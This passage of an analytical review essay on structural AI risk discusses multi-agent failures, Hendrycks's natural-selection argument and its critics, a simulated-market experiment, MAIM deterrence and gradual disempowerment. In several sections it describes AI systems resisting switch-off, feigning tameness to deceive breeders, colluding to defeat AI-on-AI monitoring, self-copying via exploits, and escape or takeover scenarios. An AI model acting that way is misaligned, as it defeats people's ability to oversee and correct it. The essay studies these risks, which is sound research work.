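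### Ways for groups of agents to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough survey of these dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is such a failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people want the agents to compete, as in a market.

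They also list seven factors that can lead to such failures.

- **Information asymmetries:** agents that know different things may deceive or misunderstand one another.
- **Network effects:** a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, can change how the whole group behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or the choices of the people who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
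- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that keep adapting to one another can create dangerous feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents may miss a deal that would benefit them all because they can't make credible promises.
- **Emergent agency:** a group can have goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents allow new kinds of attack and have new weaknesses.

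Selection pressure is the factor closest to the production web and to Bostrom's hobbyists. Hammond and colleagues also note, citing ARCHES among other works, that aligned agents can still come into conflict if their owners' interests diverge. Cooperation can also be a problem, because some proposals for controlling AI rely on one system to check another and would fail if the two colluded. An AI developer may therefore want its systems to be good at cooperating in some situations and unable to cooperate in others.

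### From a lake to an economy

Hammond and colleagues call for more open-ended simulations of groups of agents and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Some differences between GovSim and an economy or a system of states make collective failure more likely in the simulation, and others make it less likely.

Some features of the simulation make cooperation too easy. Every agent sees every catch at the end of the month, while companies and states can hide what they are doing, sometimes for years. The agents are copies of one model, so they may find it easier to agree than rivals with different histories and values would. The simulation also leaves out selection, the mechanism that makes the production web so hard to stop. A greedy agent gets more fish, but it can't use them to copy itself or drive the others away from the lake.

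Other features make cooperation too hard. The agents have no courts or police, and they have at most a year to develop rules that human communities may work out over generations. People who share fisheries have often developed such rules.

A better test of Critch's idea would let successful agents multiply, let them hide part of their catch, and give the important roles to different agents in different runs. If the fish population still collapsed regardless of which agents held those roles, the agents would have produced a small RAAP. If it survived once the agents could appoint an inspector, that would be some evidence that changing the structure can work. Neither result would be much evidence of how likely governments are to appoint inspectors.

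## Natural selection and AI races in the risk overviews of 2023

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that AI systems, unlike the greedy agents in the fishing simulation, will have something like descendants, and that this is dangerous. He expected the most influential AI systems to be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones, because the selfish systems would outcompete them.

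### Three conditions for evolution

Natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for it, and Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all of them.

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Hendrycks expected many AI systems and not just one, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and a varied group tends to make better decisions.
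- **Retention:** each generation resembles the one before. Developers adapt existing models, imitate their competitors, and reuse designs and data that worked. Exact copying isn't necessary.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. People will make more copies of a system that is accurate and efficient, for example.

Hendrycks's critics accept that AI systems can meet these three conditions. But web browsers, which he used as an example of evolution outside biology, meet them too. Internet Explorer died out partly because it had a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. Selection made browsers safer in that case, so the conditions aren't enough to predict which traits will spread.

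Hendrycks therefore needed a separate argument for selfishness, by which he meant behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A company that tells its AI system "don't get caught breaking the law" gives it more options than a more responsible company that says "don't break the law", so the first company's system will generally do better. A system that only seems useful can sell as well as one that is useful. A system that a company can't run without is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. Companies would also stop checking their systems' decisions after months without a mistake, because checking takes time.

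Animals sometimes help one another, mostly when they are related or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks thought neither reason was likely to make AI systems kind to people, because an AI system's closest relatives would be other AI systems, and people would have little to offer a system that was better than them at everything.

He defined selfishness very broadly, writing that an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. Selfish systems in this sense are already common, but that is weak evidence that future systems will resist being switched off.

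Hendrycks also argued that competition had already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models have abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each step, systems became more capable and people understood them less well. This is a loss of safety, but competition may not fully explain it, since a developer without rivals might also have preferred the method that worked better.

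### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish variant makes up 1% of the AI systems in use and grows 10% faster per round than the rest. After t rounds its share is

1.1ᵗ / (1.1ᵗ + 99)

| Rounds | Share of the selfish variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 100 | 99% |

If a round lasts a month, the variant's share passes half after about four years. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, this would take 462 rounds. Hendrycks thought AI generations could eventually last minutes, in which case even 462 rounds would not take long.

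By the same calculation, removing a small share of the selfish copies might be enough to stop the variant. If developers find and withdraw 10% of them in every round, the ratio of selfish copies to the rest is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each time, and the variant slowly disappears. If they withdraw only 5%, the variant still exceeds half of all copies after about 105 rounds. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can recognise selfish systems and are willing to remove them.

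### Tame machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that people have been doing exactly this, and they compare AI systems to domestic animals. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. On their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4; GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

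Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but his conclusion that selection produces selfish creatures is true mainly of blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that a clever system could pretend to be tame. They argue that a system with this plan is already selfish, so the plan can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and the developers would have to fail to react effectively at every stage. This is a good argument against the evolutionary case, but it is less reassuring about AI in general because, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out other catastrophes caused by deceptive systems.

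They also stress that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision, or went feral, would be a grave danger.

### Competition among the breeders

The natural reply is that the breeders are competing too. If a company withdraws a profitable system because it is slightly untrustworthy, and its customers move to a competitor that still sells a similar one, the calculation above applies to careless companies as it does to selfish systems.

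Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar argument in *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They write that even if the original developers favour docile systems, online platforms may later select for whatever keeps users engaged, attackers for offensive capability, and markets for early release over safety. They add that selecting AI systems for intelligence may affect how easy they are to control, unlike breeding farm animals for traits such as fur or milk.

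In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that having many breeders does not make selection blind. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs, and they produced great variety rather than one dominant and dangerous type. If a company breeds AI systems to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's desire for profit, as with cigarettes. He also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control.

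The chess example is weak, because a chess program can only play chess. The comparison with dogs also has a gap, because someone who liked poodles could keep breeding them however many greyhounds the neighbours had, whereas a company that sells a less profitable AI system may go bankrupt. AI systems will stay varied only if companies with different goals can stay in business.

Structural pessimists can agree with Boudry about cigarettes, since they worry that people under competition will choose harmful products. But his argument counts against the more specific prediction that market competition will give AI systems a will to survive and dominate.

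Boudry and Friederich offer some evidence that competition need not make products dangerous. Flying has become much safer in a competitive market, and nuclear power has also become safer. In both industries, regulators and courts punished carelessness, and airline passengers could take their business elsewhere. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 had exposed its poor security. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

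### Selection for what the breeders can see

People may also breed for a trait they don't want because they mistake it for one they do want. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, with people still acting as breeders by deciding how much computing power each system's successors get. If a system can gain resources both through real ability and by deceiving its evaluators, selection favours both. For instance, a system with an ability of 9 that makes evaluators overrate it by 2 is rated 11, so it beats an honest system with an ability of 10.

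Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. But an experiment with AI agents shows that an objective measure can also go wrong. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

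In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit, and wrong answers cost nothing. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. A third condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two random agents each round. They ran each condition ten times.

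| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so charging for tokens removed the careful agents, even though the market did not reward mistakes. Accuracy seemed to rise with random replacement, though the change was not statistically significant. The rewriting alone therefore probably doesn't explain the fall to 10%.

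The agents never learned the payment rules or received any feedback, so none of them could have been trying to cheat. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce bad behaviour without bad intentions. But the market paid for wrong answers, and few customers would keep doing that once they noticed. The agents also became careless, which is very different from seeking power. When mistakes cost money, the same process produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would predict. The experiment is most worrying for qualities that buyers can't check.

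### AI systems that go feral

Boudry thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-copying AI systems, by accident or on purpose. Attempts to destroy them would then favour the ones hardest to destroy, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He still doesn't expect the end of the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in a similar contest for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes one exception, the large animals that prehistoric humans hunted to extinction, but adds that feral AI systems would have to compete with tame ones.

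This exception closely resembles the case Hendrycks fears, because the humans were much more intelligent than the animals. People could rely on tame AI systems for protection only if they had built highly capable systems that were really aligned with their interests. Boudry's optimism about feral systems therefore depends on a good solution to the alignment problem.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) cited studies in which AI systems had already copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the target computers. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved. For evolution to take over, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete for many generations. They also argued that even careful breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a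 million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until somebody defines measurable thresholds. Their request is sensible because the main disagreement is about how close current AI systems are to going feral, and neither side has proposed a way to measure that.

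### Four sources of catastrophe

Three months after his paper on natural selection, Hendrycks published a broader survey with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sorts the dangers into four groups by type of cause and devotes a section to AI races.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Somebody uses AI to do harm |
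| AI race | Environmental | Competition pushes people to deploy unsafe AI systems or hand over control to them |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Human error and complex systems lead to a disaster |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | People lose control of a system more intelligent than they are |

These groups overlap a good deal, since a company in a hurry is more likely both to have an accident and to release a system it can't control.

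The military half of the race chapter covers weapons that act faster than people can. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Weapons this fast could create the pressure to automate that Bob Work had described. The chapter compares the danger to the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems retaliate against each other before anyone can stop them.

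Its best historical case is from September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His judgement may have determined the outcome, so the situation was not structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Automatic retaliation would make such a situation more structural, because no officer would be in a position to change the outcome.

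The corporate half uses two product failures as examples. Ford hurried the Pinto to market to compete with imported cars, although its fuel tank was near the rear bumper and could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Boeing rushed out the 737 MAX to keep up with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. The chapter's AI example is from February 2023, when Microsoft's chief executive declared that a race had begun in internet search, and within weeks the company's new chatbot was sending users threatening messages.

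Boudry and Friederich count aviation as a success, while the race chapter cites the 737 MAX as a failure. Both can be right, since flying became safer over decades partly because investigators studied each crash and the industry changed its aircraft and rules. Rivalry can still lead a company to take a terrible risk, and changes made after a crash come too late for the people on board. Aviation's record is therefore little comfort about an accident that could kill everybody.

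The last part of the chapter returns to natural selection and predicts that continued automation will create an ecosystem of competing AI systems that people may be unable to control in the long run. The cases of Ford and Boeing don't directly support this prediction, because people remained in charge at both companies throughout and made the bad decisions themselves.

### Sorting risks by who is responsible

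Also in June 2023, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classified AI risks by responsibility. Stuart Russell is a co-author of a standard AI textbook. He and Critch wanted an exhaustive taxonomy that included risks that don't come from a single misaligned system, so they used a decision tree. Its questions about who caused the harm and what they expected lead to one of six types.

| Type | Who is responsible, and what they expected |
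|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody in particular is mainly responsible |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a large effect on society |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect, but a good one |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators knew about the harm and accepted it as a side effect |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals used AI to do harm |
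| 6. State weaponisation | A state used AI as a weapon |

Critch's production web is one of the stories that illustrate the first type, because so many companies build it that no single one is responsible for the outcome.

This classification is useful for lawyers and regulators because it shows whom they could hold to account, but it is less useful for measuring how much of the danger comes from competition. If two laboratories race and one knowingly releases a system that causes a disaster, that would probably be type 4, since the culprit is easy to identify. Yet the laboratory might never have released the system without a rival. A race could also contribute to type 3, by leaving developers less time for tests, or to type 6, by making states afraid of each other. Type 1 therefore contains only some of the disasters that structural pessimists have in mind.

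### Deterrence between states

By 2025 Hendrycks had turned from describing races to proposing a way to stop one. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three argue that no great power would let a rival gain a large lead in AI. The rival might lose control of its superintelligence, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and use it against other states. Either way, those states would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded. They could begin with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

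Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would tend to lead to extreme escalation, and the worst outcome they foresee is that everyone dies. They hope states that understand this will not try to get far ahead.

The reasoning applies whether or not the alignment problem is solved, because a state has as much reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence if the rival can control it as if it can't. It also suggests that limits could be enforced without a singleton, because each state threatens to penalize the other.

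How well the threat of sabotage deters racing depends on how reliable and how severe the sabotage is. Suppose a state gets 5 by holding back, 10 by racing successfully, and 3 if its rival wrecks the project. Racing is then worth 10(1 − q) + 3q, where q is the chance of successful sabotage, so the state holds back only if q is above about 71%. If sabotage instead leads to a war worth −10 to that state, any chance above 25% is enough to deter it. These numbers are invented, but the tradeoff they illustrate is real. Mild sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state, while a threat severe enough to work without being reliable would do enormous damage if carried out.

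This is close to an objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises MAIM for risking military escalation. A state that expects sabotage can protect its computers against cyberattacks and move them to places that saboteurs can't reach. Its rivals might then be able to threaten it only with ballistic missiles, and deterrence would depend on their willingness to start a war between nuclear powers over a computer program.

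*Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics agree that a sprint for dominance is a bad idea. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state's own behaviour affects whether its rival races, so the state shouldn't treat the rival's racing as fixed. Winning with an aligned system also wouldn't end the danger, since whoever controlled it could still misuse it, perhaps years later.

Timing is also a difficulty. During the Cold War, a state could threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it has to act before the rival succeeds, so it must notice the project in time and judge correctly how close it is to succeeding. The threat comes too late if the state underestimates the rival's progress, and overestimating it may lead the state to attack a rival that was no danger.

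MAIM would also do little about the process that Hendrycks described in 2023. A state can bomb a data centre where its rival is training a superintelligence, but it has no such target if thousands of ordinary companies, some of them its own, each replace an AI system with a slightly less scrupulous one.

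## Gradual disempowerment, 2024 to 2026

Gradual disempowerment is now the usual name in writing on AI risk for the danger that humans lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, without any sudden takeover. Thousands of firms and public offices may each hand a little more of their work to AI every year, with no single project that a rival state could sabotage. The name dates from January 2025, but three works from 2024 had already made parts of the argument.

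### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that discrimination, surveillance and misinformation could lead to an existential catastrophe. Most researchers who feared extinction had treated these smaller harms as a separate subject.

She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, which she regards as the conventional view, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

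Her method, systems analysis, traces how a small disturbance spreads through a network of connected parts, how feedback amplifies it, and how the whole network changes abruptly at some threshold. For example, a government increases surveillance, its citizens resist, and it responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals commit widespread identity theft by hacking smart mirrors and refrigerators. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared.

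Weakened resilience can make societal collapse much more likely even if shocks get no worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a severe shock hits society in one year out of ten. If society can withstand 99% of such shocks, it has about a 3% chance of collapsing within 30 years. If accumulated damage means it can withstand only 70%, the chance rises to about 60%.

Damage accumulates only if it happens faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility grows overall, so her scenario shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen, not that it is likely. The deadlier germs also complicate the example, since one of them might cause a decisive catastrophe on its own. Her hypothesis also ends in a collapse, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require, because institutions could keep functioning very well after they stop serving people.

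### The kind of state that competition favours

*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, appeared in International Studies Quarterly in December 2024 and examines how competition between states affects the people who live in them. Under competition, MacInnes and co-authors write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Kulveit and colleagues summarise the article as saying that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. An invention that looks beneficial can make people worse off if it helps unequal states compete.

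In a hypothetical example, a generous state produces 200 units a year before automation because its people are healthy and well educated. It spends 80 on them and has 120 left for weapons and research. A harsh state produces 100, spends 20 on its people and has 80 left, so generosity is an advantage. Once machines do nearly all the work, both states produce 500. If the generous state then spends 200 on its people and the harsh one 50, they have 300 and 450 left. Looking after its people now puts the generous state at a disadvantage, even though it hasn't become less efficient at anything.

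This extends Dafoe's 2015 argument about military and economic competition, which Kulveit and colleagues also cite. Dafoe explained why a society may be unable to refuse a technology, and MacInnes and co-authors add that the technology may then change which kinds of society can survive. How much this matters depends on how much pressure states put on one another. A state that is easy to defend, perhaps because it has nuclear weapons, could remain generous for a very long time.

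### An additional 50%

In October 2024, Critch estimated in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) that humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He saw a 35% chance that people would go extinct after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He saw another 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, then die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. In this second scenario, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

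The 50% is a share of all possible futures, including those in which humanity has already lost control. Humanity survives the first stage in 65% of futures, and Critch's figures imply that it later dies out in about 77% of those.

Critch calls the gradual route industrial dehumanization. In this scenario, a machine economy of mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and similar industries grows, while industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare, farming and education, decline. It resembles his 2021 production web, but depends much less on companies losing track of what their software is doing. It could happen even if the systems obey their owners, because he expects between 1% and 10% of humans to knowingly tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too.

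Critch uses the term successionism for the attitude of people who accept machines as humanity's successors. Some might accept this because they care only about their own goals, others because they think humanity deserves to disappear, and others because they regard AI systems as humanity's children. Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are much weaker evidence than a survey.

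A reader of the post's Alignment Forum version asked why the gradual process would be what killed people, since any technology advanced enough to run an economy without humans might also let somebody kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch partly shares this view. In a comment on the LessWrong version, he wrote that if everyone were dead by 2035, the most likely cause would be a loss of control, which might lead to industrial dehumanization. The two routes are therefore less separate than adding 35% and 50% suggests.

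The 50% also includes something close to misuse as well as structural risk, because it counts people who use obedient machines in a way they expect to end in human extinction. Competition explains how a small minority of such people might outgrow everyone else, but this is much less plausible if the other 90% or more use their own laws and obedient machines to stop them.

### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and four co-authors, including Krueger, published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it as a position paper later that year. Their version of the argument does not depend on anyone wanting AI to replace humanity. The paper makes six claims.

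1. Large societal systems such as economies and states serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
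4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, humans may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

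A ruler who wants to double the tax on bread illustrates the second claim. In a democracy, voters can remove her, which is explicit control. But even a dictator needs officials to collect the tax and soldiers willing to put down riots, and hungry workers produce less. The ruler's need for people protects them to some extent, even without a vote. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they think people underestimate it because no one has ever lived without it.

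| System | Explicit control | Implicit alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy and where to work | Firms need workers who are able and willing to work |
| Culture | People choose what to watch, share and believe | Ideas need human minds to carry them |
| State | People vote, protest and go to court | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

The whole argument depends on why institutions have treated people well. If the main reason is explicit control through votes and purchases, people could lose the implicit alignment that comes from institutions needing them without much harm. If votes and purchases have been effective mainly because institutions also needed people, explicit control may fail soon after implicit alignment does. History can't easily settle this, because no state or economy has ever done without human labour.

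### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so firms do well mainly by selling things that people want. People can spend so much largely because about 60% of income goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI, unlike earlier machines, could compete with people at nearly all kinds of work, including the new jobs that automation creates. As wages fall, the share of the economy that responds to what people want also falls.

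"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two degrees of harm. In the first, relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps more than today, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. If total output grew from 100 to 1,000 while human consumption doubled from 70 to 140, everyone could live twice as well, but their consumption would fall from 70% of the economy to 14%.

With absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to this through the prices of things that both people and machines use. Someone with an income of 100 who spends 30 on food, housing and energy has 70 left. If her income doubles, but data centres and factories bid so much for land and electricity that the price of these necessities rises sevenfold, the same quantity costs 210 and she can't afford it. If the price only triples, she has 110 left and is better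 off than before. The outcome therefore depends not only on economic growth but also on how scarce these resources are and who else wants them.

Competition makes it hard for a firm or a country to delay adopting AI, as in Critch's production web. People have less reason to train for ten years if they expect a machine to do the job by the time they qualify, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. With less training, people can become less competitive before machines are good enough to replace them.

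Kulveit and colleagues also draw on earlier work that finds a similar danger in corporations. Where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a corporation to harm human welfare if that benefits its shareholders. Today such a company still has to employ people, and some may refuse, leak documents or quietly do the job badly. An AI system that did exactly what the company wanted would remove that obstacle, which is one way better alignment could make the fourth claim more worrying.

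### Culture and the state

Culture has depended on people even more than the economy has. People tell the stories, repeat them and decide which ones to believe, so a belief that quickly ruins everyone who holds it has trouble spreading, although many destructive ideologies have spread anyway. AI can now write, recommend and discuss things, and be a friend or romantic partner. If AI systems become the main producers and audience of culture, ideas could spread without having to be good for the people they affect.

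The argument is weaker for culture than for the economy. Culture has no obvious equivalent of the labour share to measure how much control humans have, and a loss of control is hard to distinguish from ordinary cultural change that older people dislike. Hanson has described a related danger, cultural drift, in which societies lose the feedback that used to favour habits good for human welfare. According to Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks this could be catastrophic but not necessarily existential. Cultural drift doesn't require AI, so evidence that culture is getting worse would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

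Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about states on a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from their citizens' taxes. Such governments need their people less and often give them less say. AI could reduce this need further, because it could provide revenue and also do the work of officials, police and soldiers. That would remove the restraints on rulers that Bostrom discussed in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

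### From one firm's payroll to the treasury

The fifth claim is that these systems affect one another, which means a series of sensible business decisions can become a political problem.

An insurance company replaces 1,000 clerks with AI and cuts its prices, and its competitors have to do the same. Similar changes happen in other industries. Workers' taxes used to supply 80 of the government's 100 units of revenue. After some years they supply only 10, but highly automated firms supply 150, so the government is richer. A general strike would once have threatened 80% of its revenue and now threatens about 6%.

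The firms can threaten to move abroad, so the government listens when they ask for looser rules on automation. It also uses its extra revenue to automate the tax office and much of the police, so it needs fewer people who are willing to carry out its orders. Meanwhile, the firms pay for AI-written news and entertainment that presents all this as progress, and some of it is. Few voters object, the rules are loosened, and the next insurance company automates faster.

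Elections continue throughout, but the consequences for a government of ignoring voters change. The step most likely to fail is the firms' threat to leave, because a government that can tax AI companies wherever they go has much less reason to favour them. Taxing them this way would require an agreement between governments, which raises the same coordination problem as before.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can merely shift the burden. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people who used to get their income from many different employers would then all depend on the state, so it would matter much more that the state keeps serving them. If they then rely on a free press to control the state, more depends on the press too.

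Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 10% chance of ceasing to serve people, and people stay safe as long as at least one of them still does. If the three are independent, the chance that all fail is 0.1%. If the economy and culture serve people only because the state makes them, the chance is 10%. Income support could therefore relieve poverty while leaving people less secure politically, though people without wages would still need it immediately.

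### Would votes be enough?

A constitution divides power among people who can refuse to cooperate. A court can strike down an illegal order, but it relies on officials to carry out the ruling, and they sometimes disobey a president who ignores it. If AI systems do the work of those officials and answer only to the president, the court still exists but has nobody to enforce its decisions. The disempowerment argument is most convincing here, because a few changes in who controls the police and the army could disable many other protections at once.

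Pensioners are some evidence on the other side. They mostly don't work, they don't serve in the army, and they could hardly threaten a government by striking. Yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Explicit control, such as voting, can evidently protect people the economy no longer needs. But pensioners live among workers who love them, expect to grow old themselves, and help keep elections fair, so we can't infer from their example what would happen if nearly everyone were in the same position.

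People would also have AI advisers that, if loyal, could warn them and help them organise. Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt, among others, have discussed whether aligned AI would prevent disempowerment in this way.

### Would owning capital be enough?

Humans own nearly everything today, but Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that ownership may not protect them if AI and robots do all the work. As owners, humans might expect to live on the income from an extremely productive economy. Millidge compares them to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which began with most of the land and a great deal of political power but lost its dominance to people who were better at running the new economy.

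This is a useful warning against treating ownership as permanent, because property depends on a state that enforces it and on owners who can tell whether their managers are cheating them. But the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute. Aristocratic families lost most of their power over several generations, and many remained comfortable. A similar loss of control would be an existential catastrophe only if it deprived humanity of most of its potential.

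Aristocrats also had to hire managers with ambitions of their own. Bostrom noted in 2014 that an owner would be in a stronger position than those aristocrats were if the owner's AI system invested as well as anybody else's and had no other aims. Whether capital protects people therefore depends partly on whether they own any, and partly on solving the technical problem of building such a system.

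### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is a series of essays built on the comparison with rentier states. The title refers to the "resource curse": countries with abundant oil or minerals tend to do worse at improving ordinary people's lives than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have similar incentives, with less reason to spend on people's schooling or health because they will get little return from it. In an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago thought that advanced AI looked much more like coal or oil than like the plough or the computer, because only very wealthy actors could develop it and a few companies would control it.

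The comparison with oil states is imperfect. Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. This suggests that the order of events matters, and that countries that are democratic when AI arrives may be able to stay that way. The evidence is also hard to interpret because some oil states might have been badly governed without oil. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little political power, which looks more like relative disempowerment than starvation.

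Rentier states might be too reassuring as a guide to AI's effects, because even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces and drill its wells. Its customers are mostly people with jobs in other countries, and its subjects can sometimes leave for a country that wants their labour. None of this would be true if AI replaced human work everywhere.

*The Intelligence Curse*, however, makes little attempt to show that bad government would lead to extinction. When a reader raised this in a discussion of the series on LessWrong, the reply was that the essays were written mainly for other audiences, and that the case for alignment research and for hardening society against attacks holds even if the risks are catastrophic but not existential. That is a reasonable choice for policy essays, but it means that someone can accept the entire incentive argument and still think an existential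 catastrophe very unlikely.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) raised a similar concern in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, in the same month as Kulveit and colleagues. He thought that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots had overshadowed AI's political and economic dangers. AI might differ from earlier automation, he argued, because it can do cognitive work, spread worldwide, serve almost any purpose and matter to national security. He acknowledged that AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, but considered the breakdown of democratic institutions in a highly concentrated economy a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Critch, by contrast, thought a gradual loss of control more likely than not if humanity survived the arrival of advanced AI. Carvalho and Critch describe related mechanisms, so much of their disagreement must be about how strong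 those mechanisms are and how well institutions would respond.

### Noticing in time

Each step towards disempowerment may look like an improvement. The insurance customers pay less, the government has more money, and the person with an AI friend is less lonely. Nobody has to hide anything, so there may never be a scandal that makes people stop. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human influence directly, including how much of the economy still depends on human labour and how far AI has taken over cultural and political functions.

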